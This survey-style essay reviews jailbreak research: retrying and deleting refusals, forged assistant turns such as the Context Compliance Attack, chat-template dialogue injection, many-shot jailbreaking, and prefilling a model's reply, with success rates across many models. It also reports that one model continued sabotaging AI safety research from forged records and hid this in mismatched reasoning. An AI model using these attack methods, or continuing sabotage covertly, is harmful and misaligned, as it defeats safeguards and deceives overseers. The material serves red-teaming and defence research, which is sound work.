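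Hughes and colleagues found that success over N tries roughly followed a power law, −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. Using 1,000 tries, they forecast the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of about 4 percentage points. Biroli (2026) disputes this law in *Escaping Alignment*, treating the success rate as an average over requests of unequal difficulty. He finds that log-difficulty roughly follows a bell curve in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The exponent then drifts as N grows, and the success rate eventually climbs faster than a fixed power law predicts. This may be why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a chat user can't do, but a smaller test with altered characters gave similar results.

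### Deleting the refusal

Automated testing tools routinely use branching. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. When the target model refuses, the attacking program erases the last question from the target's history, keeps its own record of it and tries a new wording, up to ten times. The paper likens this to regenerating or editing a question in ChatGPT. Researchers ran the same attack for *PsychoPass* (2026) with a testing toolkit called PyRIT. The conversations they recorded leave out the deleted branches, so readers can't tell how often the model refused.

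*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of this procedure matters. Its attacking program deletes any turn that fails to raise a judge's harm score, but keeps a summary of what it tried and why that failed. Averaged over tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the program succeeded on 51% of tasks in at least one of five runs. Success fell to 36% without the deletions, and also to 36% with deletions but no memory of the failed attempts, so erasing refusals gained almost nothing by itself. Replacing the summary with the judge's explanation of each failure brought success back up to 48%.

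Some models become more cautious when a refusal stays in the history. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August 2026. Each model received a large request designed to provoke a refusal, then a smaller version with the first exchange still visible. The 60 small requests were low-stakes, asking for a negative opinion about some kind of institution. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 25% of them when Jordan asked directly but under 2% after the larger request. GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance fell from 59% to 43%. A user could recover the higher rates by deleting the first exchange.

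Claude Opus 5 went the other way, with compliance rising from 29% to 66% after a refusal, so deleting the refusal would make it less likely to comply. But no model complied significantly more often after a refusal on requests that the models had refused on public benchmarks, which mostly sought something usable such as instructions or code. Opus 5's compliance on these requests fell by 13 percentage points.

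### Whether long conversations are just more tries

Multi-turn attacks often succeed far more than single prompts do, and researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from repetition. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% within one. The paper attributes the improvement to the attacker's use of feedback. But if every request had the same 35% chance of succeeding on each try, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 88% of the time. Some requests are less likely to succeed than others, so plain repetition would probably fall short of 88%, and measuring by how much would require an experiment that sends the first prompt five times.

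*MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for the whole field, since a stronger result may reflect better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or just a larger search budget. *PsychJail* (2026) used persuasion over up to five turns against four models. The median successful attack worked on the first turn, and the average was between 1.2 and 1.4 turns, so later turns contributed little. However, the attacker's training rewarded early success, which would favour this pattern.

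Other evidence suggests that the conversation itself matters. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts with multi-turn conversations, allowing one attempt at each, and the conversations exposed more failures. They also drew more replies from the model, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of conversation from that of repetition. Novikova and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They gave every version of their method the same budget of 20 queries per run, and success still ranged from 36% to 51% depending on what the attacker remembered. They have not yet compared their method with repeated single prompts at the same budget. Repetition probably explains a good part of the advantage, and learning between tries adds to it.

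### Results on newer commercial models

Most of the available figures on how often attacks on leading commercial models succeed after repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The attacker is not the user, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every scenario had carried a 4.7% risk on each attempt, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that some scenarios were much more vulnerable than others.

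The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards cut the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The Decoder reports that the success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for the newer Opus 5.

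Jordan's study tests re-asking more directly. Six commercial models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to 7,664 benchmark prompts. Jordan then gave each refused prompt, except the clearly harmful ones, to the same model four more times in fresh conversations. Of the roughly 4,500 refusals retested, at least 399 (9%) produced a mix of refusals and other answers. So current models are also inconsistent about refusing when the history is unchanged, at least on borderline requests.

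### Why signatures don't help, and what would

A service could attach a cryptographic signature to each reply, a code that lets it check later whether anyone has altered the text. This would expose a forged assistant message, but a regenerated reply would pass the check because the model wrote it. If the signature also covered the preceding messages, a user couldn't move an answer to a different question, but regenerated replies would still pass. The conversation the user keeps doesn't show how many replies they discarded.

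Lowering the risk of each reply helps against any pattern of retries. To keep the total risk over 10,000 tries below 1%, the chance that any one reply is harmful must be at most about one in a million. Confirming that by ordinary sampling would take about three million replies, all harmless, for each history. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become more common. They sample from this altered model, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording doesn't show that the edits a user might make are also low-risk.

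Limits on retries work well only when the risk is spread evenly across requests. In the table, allowing three tries instead of ten cuts the success rate from 18% to 5.9% in the even case, but only from 5.0% to 3.9% in the concentrated case, because a request with p = 40% still succeeds 78% of the time within three tries. Limits are more effective against branching. Allowing two tries per step instead of five cuts the success rate in the three-step example from 58% to 13%. But limits would inconvenience people who regenerate harmless replies, and a limit that counts only exact repeats would miss a slightly edited question.

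Retries can also defeat a safety check if the check itself involves chance. In SAGE, the model gives a new verdict with every reply, so a user who regenerates the reply gets another try at a favourable verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same text. A user could still get a new verdict by editing the question.

The remaining option is for services to remember refusals after the user has deleted them. Novikova and colleagues suggest keeping a record of refused or abandoned exchanges, or a short summary, and making it available to the model or to a separate monitor. Jordan's results give some reason to prefer the monitor, since Opus 5 became more willing to give opinions after a refusal in the same conversation. To be of much use, the record would have to cover every branch and any new chats the user starts, which requires account-level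 monitoring. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software that would keep the record and can turn it off.

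## Forged assistant messages in earlier turns

A user who controls the whole history can write an assistant message themselves instead of regenerating replies until the model produces a useful one. They end the forged message with the usual closing marker and add a new user message. The model then begins a fresh reply as it would in an unaltered conversation, even though the user wrote one of the earlier assistant messages.

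Suppose a user forges an assistant message that talks about banana bread and ends by offering a recipe with walnuts, then replies "yes". The model will almost certainly write that recipe, because in the text that models learn from, people who make an offer and hear "yes" usually follow through. The word "yes" doesn't mention bread, so the reply depends almost entirely on the forged message. An attacker can do the same with a harmful subject by putting the request in the assistant's offer and using the last user message only to accept it.

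The forged message can also replace a refusal. If the model would have declined the user's first message, the unaltered history would contain that refusal, and some models become more cautious after a refusal.

### How much an earlier exchange can change

Even a genuine history can greatly change a model's answer. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* reports a test of three requests that build on one another. The model complied with the second request 36.2% of the time when that request opened the conversation, and 99.99% of the time when it followed the first request and the model's answer. The model complied with the third request 17.3% of the time after the second alone, and 99.9% of the time after the first and second.

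The researchers then cut the model's last reply down to its first sentence and restored the rest one sentence at a time. At each step they measured how likely the next reply was to begin with "Sure", which they counted as success, or with "I", which they counted as failure. They repeated the test without the most influential sentence and concluded that the effect came from the reply as a whole. Shortening the replies was already a form of tampering with the transcript, even though it only removed text. All of these figures come from a single set of requests, so they show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is.

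Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, made a similar comparison with 1,500 scenarios and seven models. Each scenario had five user messages, starting with innocent questions and ending with a harmful request. The researchers sent either all five messages in sequence or only the last one. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human readers 98% of the time.

| Model | Illegal activities, last message only | Illegal activities, full script | Offensive content, last message only | Offensive content, full script |
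|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For requests about illegal activities, the history made every GPT model more compliant, by 3 to 33 percentage points. For offensive content, it raised compliance in three of the models and lowered it in two. The offensive-content requests asked for a first-person defence of an offensive view, and the GPT models complied with more than 70% of them without any history, which left less room for an increase.

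Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash is nearly immune to such attacks. But each model wrote its own replies to the scripted questions, so a cautious model had a cautious history. The experiment doesn't measure how the models would respond if a forger replaced those replies with compliant ones.

### The Context Compliance Attack

In March 2025, Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft published a simple forgery called the Context Compliance Attack. The history begins with a user message on a sensitive topic. In a forged reply, the assistant briefly discusses the topic, says it is willing to say more, and asks a yes-or-no question offering the specific content that the model would normally withhold. In the last message, the user answers yes. The attacker doesn't need to search for special wording and sends the whole history to the model in one request.

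Russinovich and Salem tested forged assistant messages on 18 models with 11 tasks, which included recipes for drugs and poisons, a ransomware program and a sexually explicit scene. They made five attempts at each task, counted it as completed if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand. Both sizes of Llama 3.1 completed all 11 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 completed nine, and its reasoning model o1 completed six. Only two models, the older Llama 2 7B and 70B, completed none. Russinovich and Salem also observed that a model that had given restricted information on one topic could become more likely to discuss related ones, but they did not measure this.

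The experiment had no control in which models got the same tasks without the forged message. This matters most for the milder tasks, such as a rant about inflation full of swearing and a story in which one man cuts another with a blade during a fight. A model might well write either when asked directly, so these successes don't show that the forgery made a difference. It probably did for the ricin and methamphetamine recipes, which developers train models to refuse, but the size of the effect is unknown. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, GPT-5 complied with 29% of requests about illegal activities without any history, so the compliance rate without a forged message can't be assumed to be zero.

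The set is also small, with only eleven tasks. Each task accounts for about nine percentage points of a model's score, and there is only one example of each kind of harm.

Counting a task as a success if any of five attempts works also mixes the effect of the forgery with that of retrying. If each attempt had a 13% chance of working, at least one of the five would succeed about half the time, and at 37% per attempt the figure would be 90%. A tick in the results can therefore mean that the model nearly always complies or that it usually refuses. Russinovich and Salem say that most tasks succeeded on the first attempt, so retries probably explain only a minority of the successes. A better experiment would make a fixed number of attempts at each task with a plain request, with a genuine history and with a forged one, and report the success rate for each.

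According to Microsoft, ChatGPT and Copilot were not susceptible, because both keep the conversation on their own servers, where users can't alter the messages. This protection doesn't extend to the underlying models. OpenAI's models were among those that complied when the researchers supplied the history themselves.

The Context Compliance Attack also defeats one of the defences that Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest, which is to judge the user's final message again without the history. The final message in their scripts contains the harmful request, but in this attack it contains only agreement, so a check that ignores the history finds nothing harmful.

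### Forging a turn inside a user message

Storing the history on a server stops users from changing old messages, but they still write the new ones. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user could exploit the chat template by typing its markers into a message. If the service treats those markers as real, the model receives a string that contains a complete assistant message followed by a second user message. A real conversation with the same words would produce an identical string. Meng and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. A service can prevent the attack by encoding any markers in user messages as ordinary text.

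The user has to know which template the service uses. Meng and colleagues devised a test that distinguishes between two candidate templates. On three open-weight models, it was right about 90% of the time within ten queries. They also argue that a company can't easily protect itself by switching to a private template. When they retrained the small model Gemma 2 2B to use Llama 3's template, its score on a general benchmark fell from 41.2 to 28.8. They made only one pass over 10,000 examples, so longer training might have preserved more of the model's quality.

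Meng and colleagues ran the open-weight models on their own hardware and used OpenAI's models through the official interface. Their success rates therefore measure how a forged history affects a model that receives it, and don't show that any public chat site would pass one to its model.

The attack has two versions, both tested on ten models. In the continuation version, a forged assistant message starts to comply with a harmful request, and the user complains that the answer is incomplete and asks for it again. In the word-substitution version, the model must solve a harmless-looking puzzle before it answers, and the harmful request appears only as the solution. This version relies on the observation that two Llama models assigned a higher probability to a compliant opening after a paragraph of harmless text than directly after the request. That observation fits the view that refusal training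 acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply.

With one attempt at each of 520 harmful requests, the continuation version succeeded 91% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, 57% on Llama 3 8B and 0% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Meng and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained the newer model against attacks that supply the start of a reply. The word-substitution version still succeeded 65% of the time on that model, and 47% on Llama 2 7B, which had completely resisted the Context Compliance Attack.

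These figures depend considerably on which safety classifier judges the responses. On GPT-4o, the word-substitution version succeeded 53% of the time when scored by one classifier and 74% when scored by its successor. Allowing ten attempts, with the request reworded after each failure, raised success to 82% on GPT-4o and 89% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Both versions also include a fake system message and two forged exchanges in which the assistant promises not to refuse. Meng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, the continuation version's success rate fell from 57% to 1% after removing the fake system message, to 37% after removing the forged promises, and to 14% after removing the step that criticises the first answer and asks for another. On Gemma 2 9B, success stayed at about 80% or higher whichever part they removed. None of these tests removed all the forged assistant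 text at once, so they don't measure its total effect.

In these attacks, the user's last message only asks for a better answer, so it looks harmless to a filter. Meng and colleagues screened prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, which let through every successful continuation attack on Gemma 2 9B and 73% of the successful word-substitution attacks.

In a system that produces pictures, a forged assistant message can contain images as well as words. Duan and Qian describe adding fabricated pictures to the assistant's turn to make it look as if the model had already made something similar. Their published examples include violent, sexual and racist pictures, but without a comparison of forged histories with and without pictures, readers can't tell whether the fabricated images helped.

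### Editing replies that the model did write

An attacker can also alter genuine replies. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, combined this with a planned series of questions leading towards a harmful goal. When the target model keeps refusing a question, their program deletes the exchange and moves on. When the target answers, a second model removes any safety warnings from the reply and rewrites the rest to read smoothly. The target then receives the edited reply as its own. Tang and colleagues reason that warnings left in the history make later refusals more likely.

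The program also revises the remaining questions after each answer. The researchers tested the two techniques separately on 50 harmful requests per model, counting only answers that a judge gave the highest harmfulness score.

| Model | Planned questions only | With edited history | With revised questions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 64% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
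| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 82% | 92% | 96% |

Editing the history changed the success rate by between −2 and +14 percentage points, with an average of +6. Revising the questions added 18 points on average. Each request accounts for two points, so several of the smaller differences amount to only one or two requests and could be due to chance. The six-point average is more reliable because it reflects 18 additional successes in 300 attempts.

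A gain of 6 points doesn't mean that forgery in general has a small effect, because the program only edited replies in which the model was already cooperating, and it removed warnings without fabricating compliance. The modest gain is consistent with Novikova and colleagues' finding that deleting refusals had almost no effect by itself.

Tang and colleagues also examined how two Llama models represented the final request internally. After the planned conversation, the activations for the final request were closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for the original harmful request were, and slightly closer when the history was longer. Earlier messages can change how the model represents the request because they come before it, while a prefill comes after. However, the attack's final requests were also worded more innocently than the originals, which may account for much of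 the difference.

### Hundreds of forged exchanges

The attacks so far use only a few forged messages. In many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers described in 2024, the prompt starts with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends with the real request. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers, writes that a few exchanges usually fail but that the chance of a harmful reply rises as more are added.

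The growth follows a power law. If n is the number of forged exchanges, it has roughly the form

−log P(harmful reply) = c·n^(−b),

where c and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. Hughes and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to repeated attempts, with the number of tries in place of n. As an illustration, take natural logarithms with c = 8 and b = 0.5. One forged exchange then gives a 0.03% chance of a harmful reply, 16 give 14%, 64 give 37% and 256 give 61%. A test with only a few exchanges would find almost nothing.

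According to Schaeffer, fine-tuning models against the attack only increased the number of exchanges it needed. In the formula, this means a larger c with b unchanged. If training doubles c to 16, the attacker needs four times as many exchanges for the same result, so 256 exchanges give 37% again. Such training is useful when the context window is short. At 100 tokens per exchange, a window of 4,000 tokens, typical in early 2023, holds about 40 exchanges, while a window of a million tokens holds 10,000.

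The attack is hard to remove because it uses the same ability that lets a model learn from a developer's handwritten examples. Schaeffer notes that learning from examples often follows this kind of power law whether or not the examples are harmful. Training a model to ignore the pattern in a long series of exchanges might therefore make it worse at following a developer's harmless examples.

Keeping the history on a server doesn't prevent this attack, because an attacker can put all the invented exchanges into a single long user message. The attack depends on the model treating an imitated dialogue somewhat like a real one, which is similar to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found with imitated reasoning. A service can limit message length, but that also affects people who paste in long documents.

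Later work made the forged exchanges more effective. *PANDAS* (2025) describes adding expressions of approval and negative examples to them, and choosing exchanges to suit the final request instead of at random. Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed while designing their scripts that mentioning a sensitive topic more often led to more refusals. This is compatible with *PANDAS*, because Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts repeated the topic in the user's questions, while many-shot jailbreaking repeats examples of an assistant complying.

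### Tests on Claude models in 2026

Newer models have replaced the commercial ones in these studies, so the success rates above are a poor guide to current products. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) includes a test of forged earlier turns. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards. Most of the tests used Mythos.

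An investigator model ran about 2,900 sessions with each Claude model compared, trying to provoke bad behaviour. It could invent users and tools, rewind the conversation and write messages in the tested model's voice. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 10. One score, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", measures concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted complete harmful messages under the tested model's name.

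On this measure, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as the older Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it does not consider this "fully novel or actively dangerous". Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Resistance to forged text has therefore not improved steadily across successive Claude models, even though Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most other alignment measures.

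These scores combine how often and how badly a model misbehaves, so they can't be converted into success rates or compared with the Context Compliance results. The judge also gave these scores only when the investigator had chosen to forge messages, so different models may have faced different forgeries.

The system card describes prefilling the current reply as more powerful than inserting complete turns. The position explanation predicts this, because a new assistant marker comes after a completed turn. Anthropic gives no figures for the difference.

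The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5 for the same system card. It gave the model records in which the model appeared to have begun sabotaging AI safety research, then let it continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the institute's tests without such records, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. Of the forged-turn experiments described here, this one comes closest to having a control, although the two sets of scenarios may have differed in other ways.

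Some of the forged records also included the model's supposed reasoning. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in those cases, its reasoning did not match its visible output 69% of the time, which the institute regards as a sign of covert behaviour. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Opus 4.8, but those models rarely continued, so their percentages are based on far fewer cases.

The institute cautions that models may never encounter such histories in real use, but it gives several reasons to take the result seriously. A model might start misbehaving without any forgery, for instance because it misjudged what the user wanted, and a tendency to continue would then prolong the misbehavior. The institute also found that all the models could distinguish its tests from real use when asked, so they may have behaved differently because they were being tested.

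Another Anthropic experiment shows that the origin of a history matters even when nobody intends to deceive the model. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut each one off just before that point, and had several models continue from there. In earlier experiments, models were more destructive when they continued their own sessions than when they continued another model's. Anthropic attributes this to selection, since it had picked those sessions because that model went wrong in them. It therefore used sessions from several models and averaged the results. A comparison between genuine and forged harmful histories would need a similar correction, or the genuine ones could look more dangerous only because of how the researchers chose them.

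Most users can use Fable 5, with its safeguards, but not Mythos 5. Anthropic ran about 440 more sessions on Fable 5 that focused on misuse. In more than half of them, a classifier passed a request to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse overall than Anthropic's other recent public models.

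## Forged openings to the current reply

After a forged assistant message, the model still writes its next reply from the beginning, so it can open with a refusal. It can't do this if the user prefills the reply by writing its first words. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and prefills "The capital is Syd", the next token will almost certainly be "ney", because little else completes the word. The model can still add that the capital is actually Canberra, but this would contradict the previous sentence of its reply, and such contradictions are rare in ordinary text.

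The user sends a harmful request along with the start of the chatbot's reply, written as if the chatbot had agreed to help or begun to answer. The first token the model generates then comes after the point where it usually refuses, and refusal training has most of its effect at that point. The user doesn't need to invent any earlier conversation. A short program can turn each request into a matching opening, so attacking with a hundred requests takes hardly more effort than with one.

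### Three openings on three small models

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a simple, readable opening succeeded much more often than text added to the end of the user's message. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested how much the wording of the opening matters by sending 100 harmful requests to three small open-weight models. They tried each request with three openings: a sentence agreeing to the request, the same sentence followed by a colon and a line break, and a title for the answer. A request counted as a success if a single judge model judged that any of the three had worked.

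By that measure, the openings succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. On Qwen, the plain sentence worked 61% of the time, and adding the colon and line break raised that to 98%. On Llama, no single opening worked more than 77% of the time.

All three models refused more than 93% of the requests when asked directly. Qwen refused the most but was also the easiest to attack with a prefill, so a model's refusal rate on direct requests can be a poor guide to its resistance. Gemma often started to comply and then broke off with a refusal, sometimes abruptly. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think this may be why prefill attacks on Gemma had a lower success rate, but they have no firm explanation.

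Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also had a program search for strings of tokens to place at the start of the reply. This raised the rate on Gemma to 31%, but on Llama it reached only 71%, below the 90% from the three handwritten forms. The search took about 119 hours on a high-end processor for the three models, compared with about 7 hours for the whole experiment with simple openings. The paper reports that this search beat the same search in the user's message by up to 64 percentage points, but the gap shrank when both searches aimed at the same sentence, and only Qwen still showed a clear difference. They conclude that developers should worry more about the simple openings.

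### Fifty models and 115 openings per request

The largest test so far comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 115 different openings for each request, using 23 strategies with five variants each. Another model, altered so that it no longer refused requests, wrote most of these openings.

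Two judge models scored each reply without seeing the opening. One rated from 0 to 5 how much the reply would help someone do harm, and the researchers rescaled this score to run from 0 to 1. The other answered only yes (1) or no (0). A reply counted as a success if the lower of the two scores was at least 0.8, so vague or half-hearted answers failed, as did any reply that only one judge considered harmful.

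Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. Write S(r, a, v) = 1 if variant v of strategy a gets a harmful answer to request r, and 0 if it does not. Then

best-strategy rate = the highest value, over all strategies a, of the share of requests r with S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one v,

any-strategy rate = the share of requests r with S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one a and v.

The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who already knows which strategy works best against the model and tries its five variants on each request. The any-strategy rate applies to an attacker who tries all 115 openings. The extra tries make both rates higher than the chance that a single attempt works.

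The researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, to separate the effect of the openings from the effect of the extra tries. They divided those replies into 23 groups of five and compared the best group with the best strategy.

| Model | Best group of five, no prefill | All 115 tries, no prefill | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
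| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23% | 67% | 91% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32% | 75% |

The openings affected Kimi-K2-Thinking far more than DeepSeek-R1, although the two models look equally unsafe in the last column. In the baseline, where someone simply kept asking, DeepSeek-R1 already answered 83% of the requests, so the openings added only 16 points. They added 91 points for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which almost never answered without one.

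Larger models were generally no harder to attack with a prefill. In the Llama 3.1 family, the best group of five plain tries succeeded on 67% of requests for the 8-billion-parameter model, 36% for the 70-billion and 23% for the 405-billion. With the best prefill strategy, the figures were 93%, 93% and 91%, so a prefill removed nearly all of the larger models' advantage in refusing direct requests. In one Qwen family, the any-strategy rate rose with size, from 70% to 84%. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. Larger models may also write more complete answers, which would pass the 0.8 threshold more often.

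Success rates varied widely by strategy. Averaged over six large models, a generic promise to help succeeded on 20% of requests, a promise that named the subject of the request on 47%, a fabricated scholarly reference on 68%, and an imitation of an internal system notice on 74%. Kwon saw similar variation on a smaller scale, with six affirmative openings leaving between 0% and 37% of refusals in place. A developer who tests a defence only against the best-known generic opening will therefore overestimate how well it works.

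### Openings inside the model's reasoning

Many of these models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and Struppek and colleagues usually placed the forged opening at the start of that reasoning. In the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful content then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers counted these replies as successful attacks. That suits open-weight models, because anyone running one on their own computer can read all of the reasoning, while someone using an app that hides it would see only the refusal.

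OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted this version fairly well, with an any-strategy rate of 25%. It usually explained briefly why it should not answer and then refused. The researchers next supplied an empty reasoning section and put the opening in the final answer, which raised the rate to 100%. Even without an affirmative opening, skipping the reasoning let 115 tries succeed on 30% of requests, compared with 0.6% when the model could reason first. Much of this model's caution evidently depends on the reasoning, which a user who has the parameters can skip.

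Some newer Qwen models mostly reasoned even when the opening tried to skip the reasoning, but they were still vulnerable to openings tailored to them. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, text that imitated how the model assesses a request succeeded on 55% of requests, compared with 32% for the best general strategy. Cutting the reasoning short after that text raised the success rate to 84%. For gpt-oss-120b, an imitation of the model's safety assessment that ended in approval reached 92% without skipping the reasoning. Ye and colleagues had similar success with imitated reasoning in the user's message, where matching the model's style also seemed to matter.

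### Whether the harmful answers were useful

A prefill might push the model into an unusual state in which it answers with plausible nonsense. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would have required experts in dangerous subjects. Instead, they measured how prefills affected answers to harmless mathematics and science questions.

gpt-oss-120b scored 96% on a mathematics test, but lost between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy, when the prefill skipped its reasoning. The opening that imitated its safety assessment lowered the score by only about 5 points, because the model could still reason. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing with most strategies. Prefills that preserve the reasoning therefore seem to leave most of a model's ability intact. Removing the reasoning reduces that ability more, though someone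 who only wants the model to recall a fact may not need the model to reason.

The researchers also compared prefilled replies with those of "uncensored" versions of three models, whose parameters other people had edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged the pairs for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled reply higher in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the uncensored model's reply higher in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. The comparison somewhat favoured prefill, because the researchers could pick the best of 115 prefilled replies but had only five from each uncensored model. For the Qwen models, a prefill therefore seems to give a noticeably worse answer than editing the parameters.

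The harmful requests were also fairly simple. Most were for general information, and none required the specialised problem-solving that a serious weapons project would involve. The success rates measure how often the models tried to help, and the mathematics results suggest that the help would usually be competent, but neither measures how much closer it would bring a user to causing harm.

### Why another test found rates below 16%

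In 2026, Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro tested prefills on models hosted by several cloud services and on the company's own servers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 15.7%. Do's article mentions 11 models but lists results for ten. Seven of the ten accepted the prefill, and the services hosting the other three rejected it before it reached the model.

The test consisted of 420 attempts per model, across 14 variants, to get malicious code or the hidden system message. Each attempt counted separately, so a model that gave in to only one of the 14 variants on every request would score 7%, whereas its any-strategy rate, as Struppek and colleagues measure it, would be 100%.

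The number of attempts matches 30 requests with 14 variants each. If the attempts were divided that way, the totals limit how many requests can have succeeded at least once. That number is lowest if the successes fall on as few requests as possible, and highest if they are spread across as many as possible.

| Model | Successful attempts out of 420 | Rate per attempt | Possible share of requests with at least one success |
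|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 15.7% | 17% to 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35 | 8.3% | 10% to 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 3.3% | 3% to 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13 | 3.1% | 3% to 43% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1.4% | 3% to 20% |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct | 3 | 0.7% | 3% to 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 0.5% | 3% to 7% |

The difference in counting could explain the whole gap between the two studies for Gemini and Claude, but not for Qwen3-32B, which both studies tested. Struppek and colleagues' any-strategy rate for that model was 98%, about twice the highest share possible in Trend Micro's test. Struppek and colleagues also tried eight times as many openings per request, and most of theirs named the subject. The two studies used different requests and presumably different standards for success, though Trend Micro's article doesn't describe its judge.

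Some of the attacks on hosted models may not have been true prefills. A service can accept a final assistant message and then close it, so that the model starts a new reply. In the published GPT-4o example, the supplied opening was unfinished JSON, but the model started new JSON with its own opening brace instead of completing it, which suggests that it was writing a new reply. If Microsoft's service did close the message, the low rates for the two GPT-4o models measure resistance to a forged finished turn, which earlier experiments suggest is a weaker attack.

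The variants that worked best also combined a prefill with a forged earlier exchange in which the assistant agreed to a permissive persona. The test had no control without forged text, and at least one listed success was mild. It was a one-line script that makes a web page show a pop-up message, a standard classroom demonstration of a security flaw. The test is good evidence that these services passed forged assistant text to their models in 2026, but its success rates are weak evidence of how dangerous that was.

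The article also concludes that instruction tuning protects models, because attacks succeeded 14 times on Qwen3-32B, which it calls a base model, and three times on Qwen3-30B-instruct. But Struppek and colleagues class Qwen3-32B as instruction-tuned too, so the difference between the two models can't support the conclusion. In their study, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model also had an any-strategy rate of 97%.

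### How the judge changes the number

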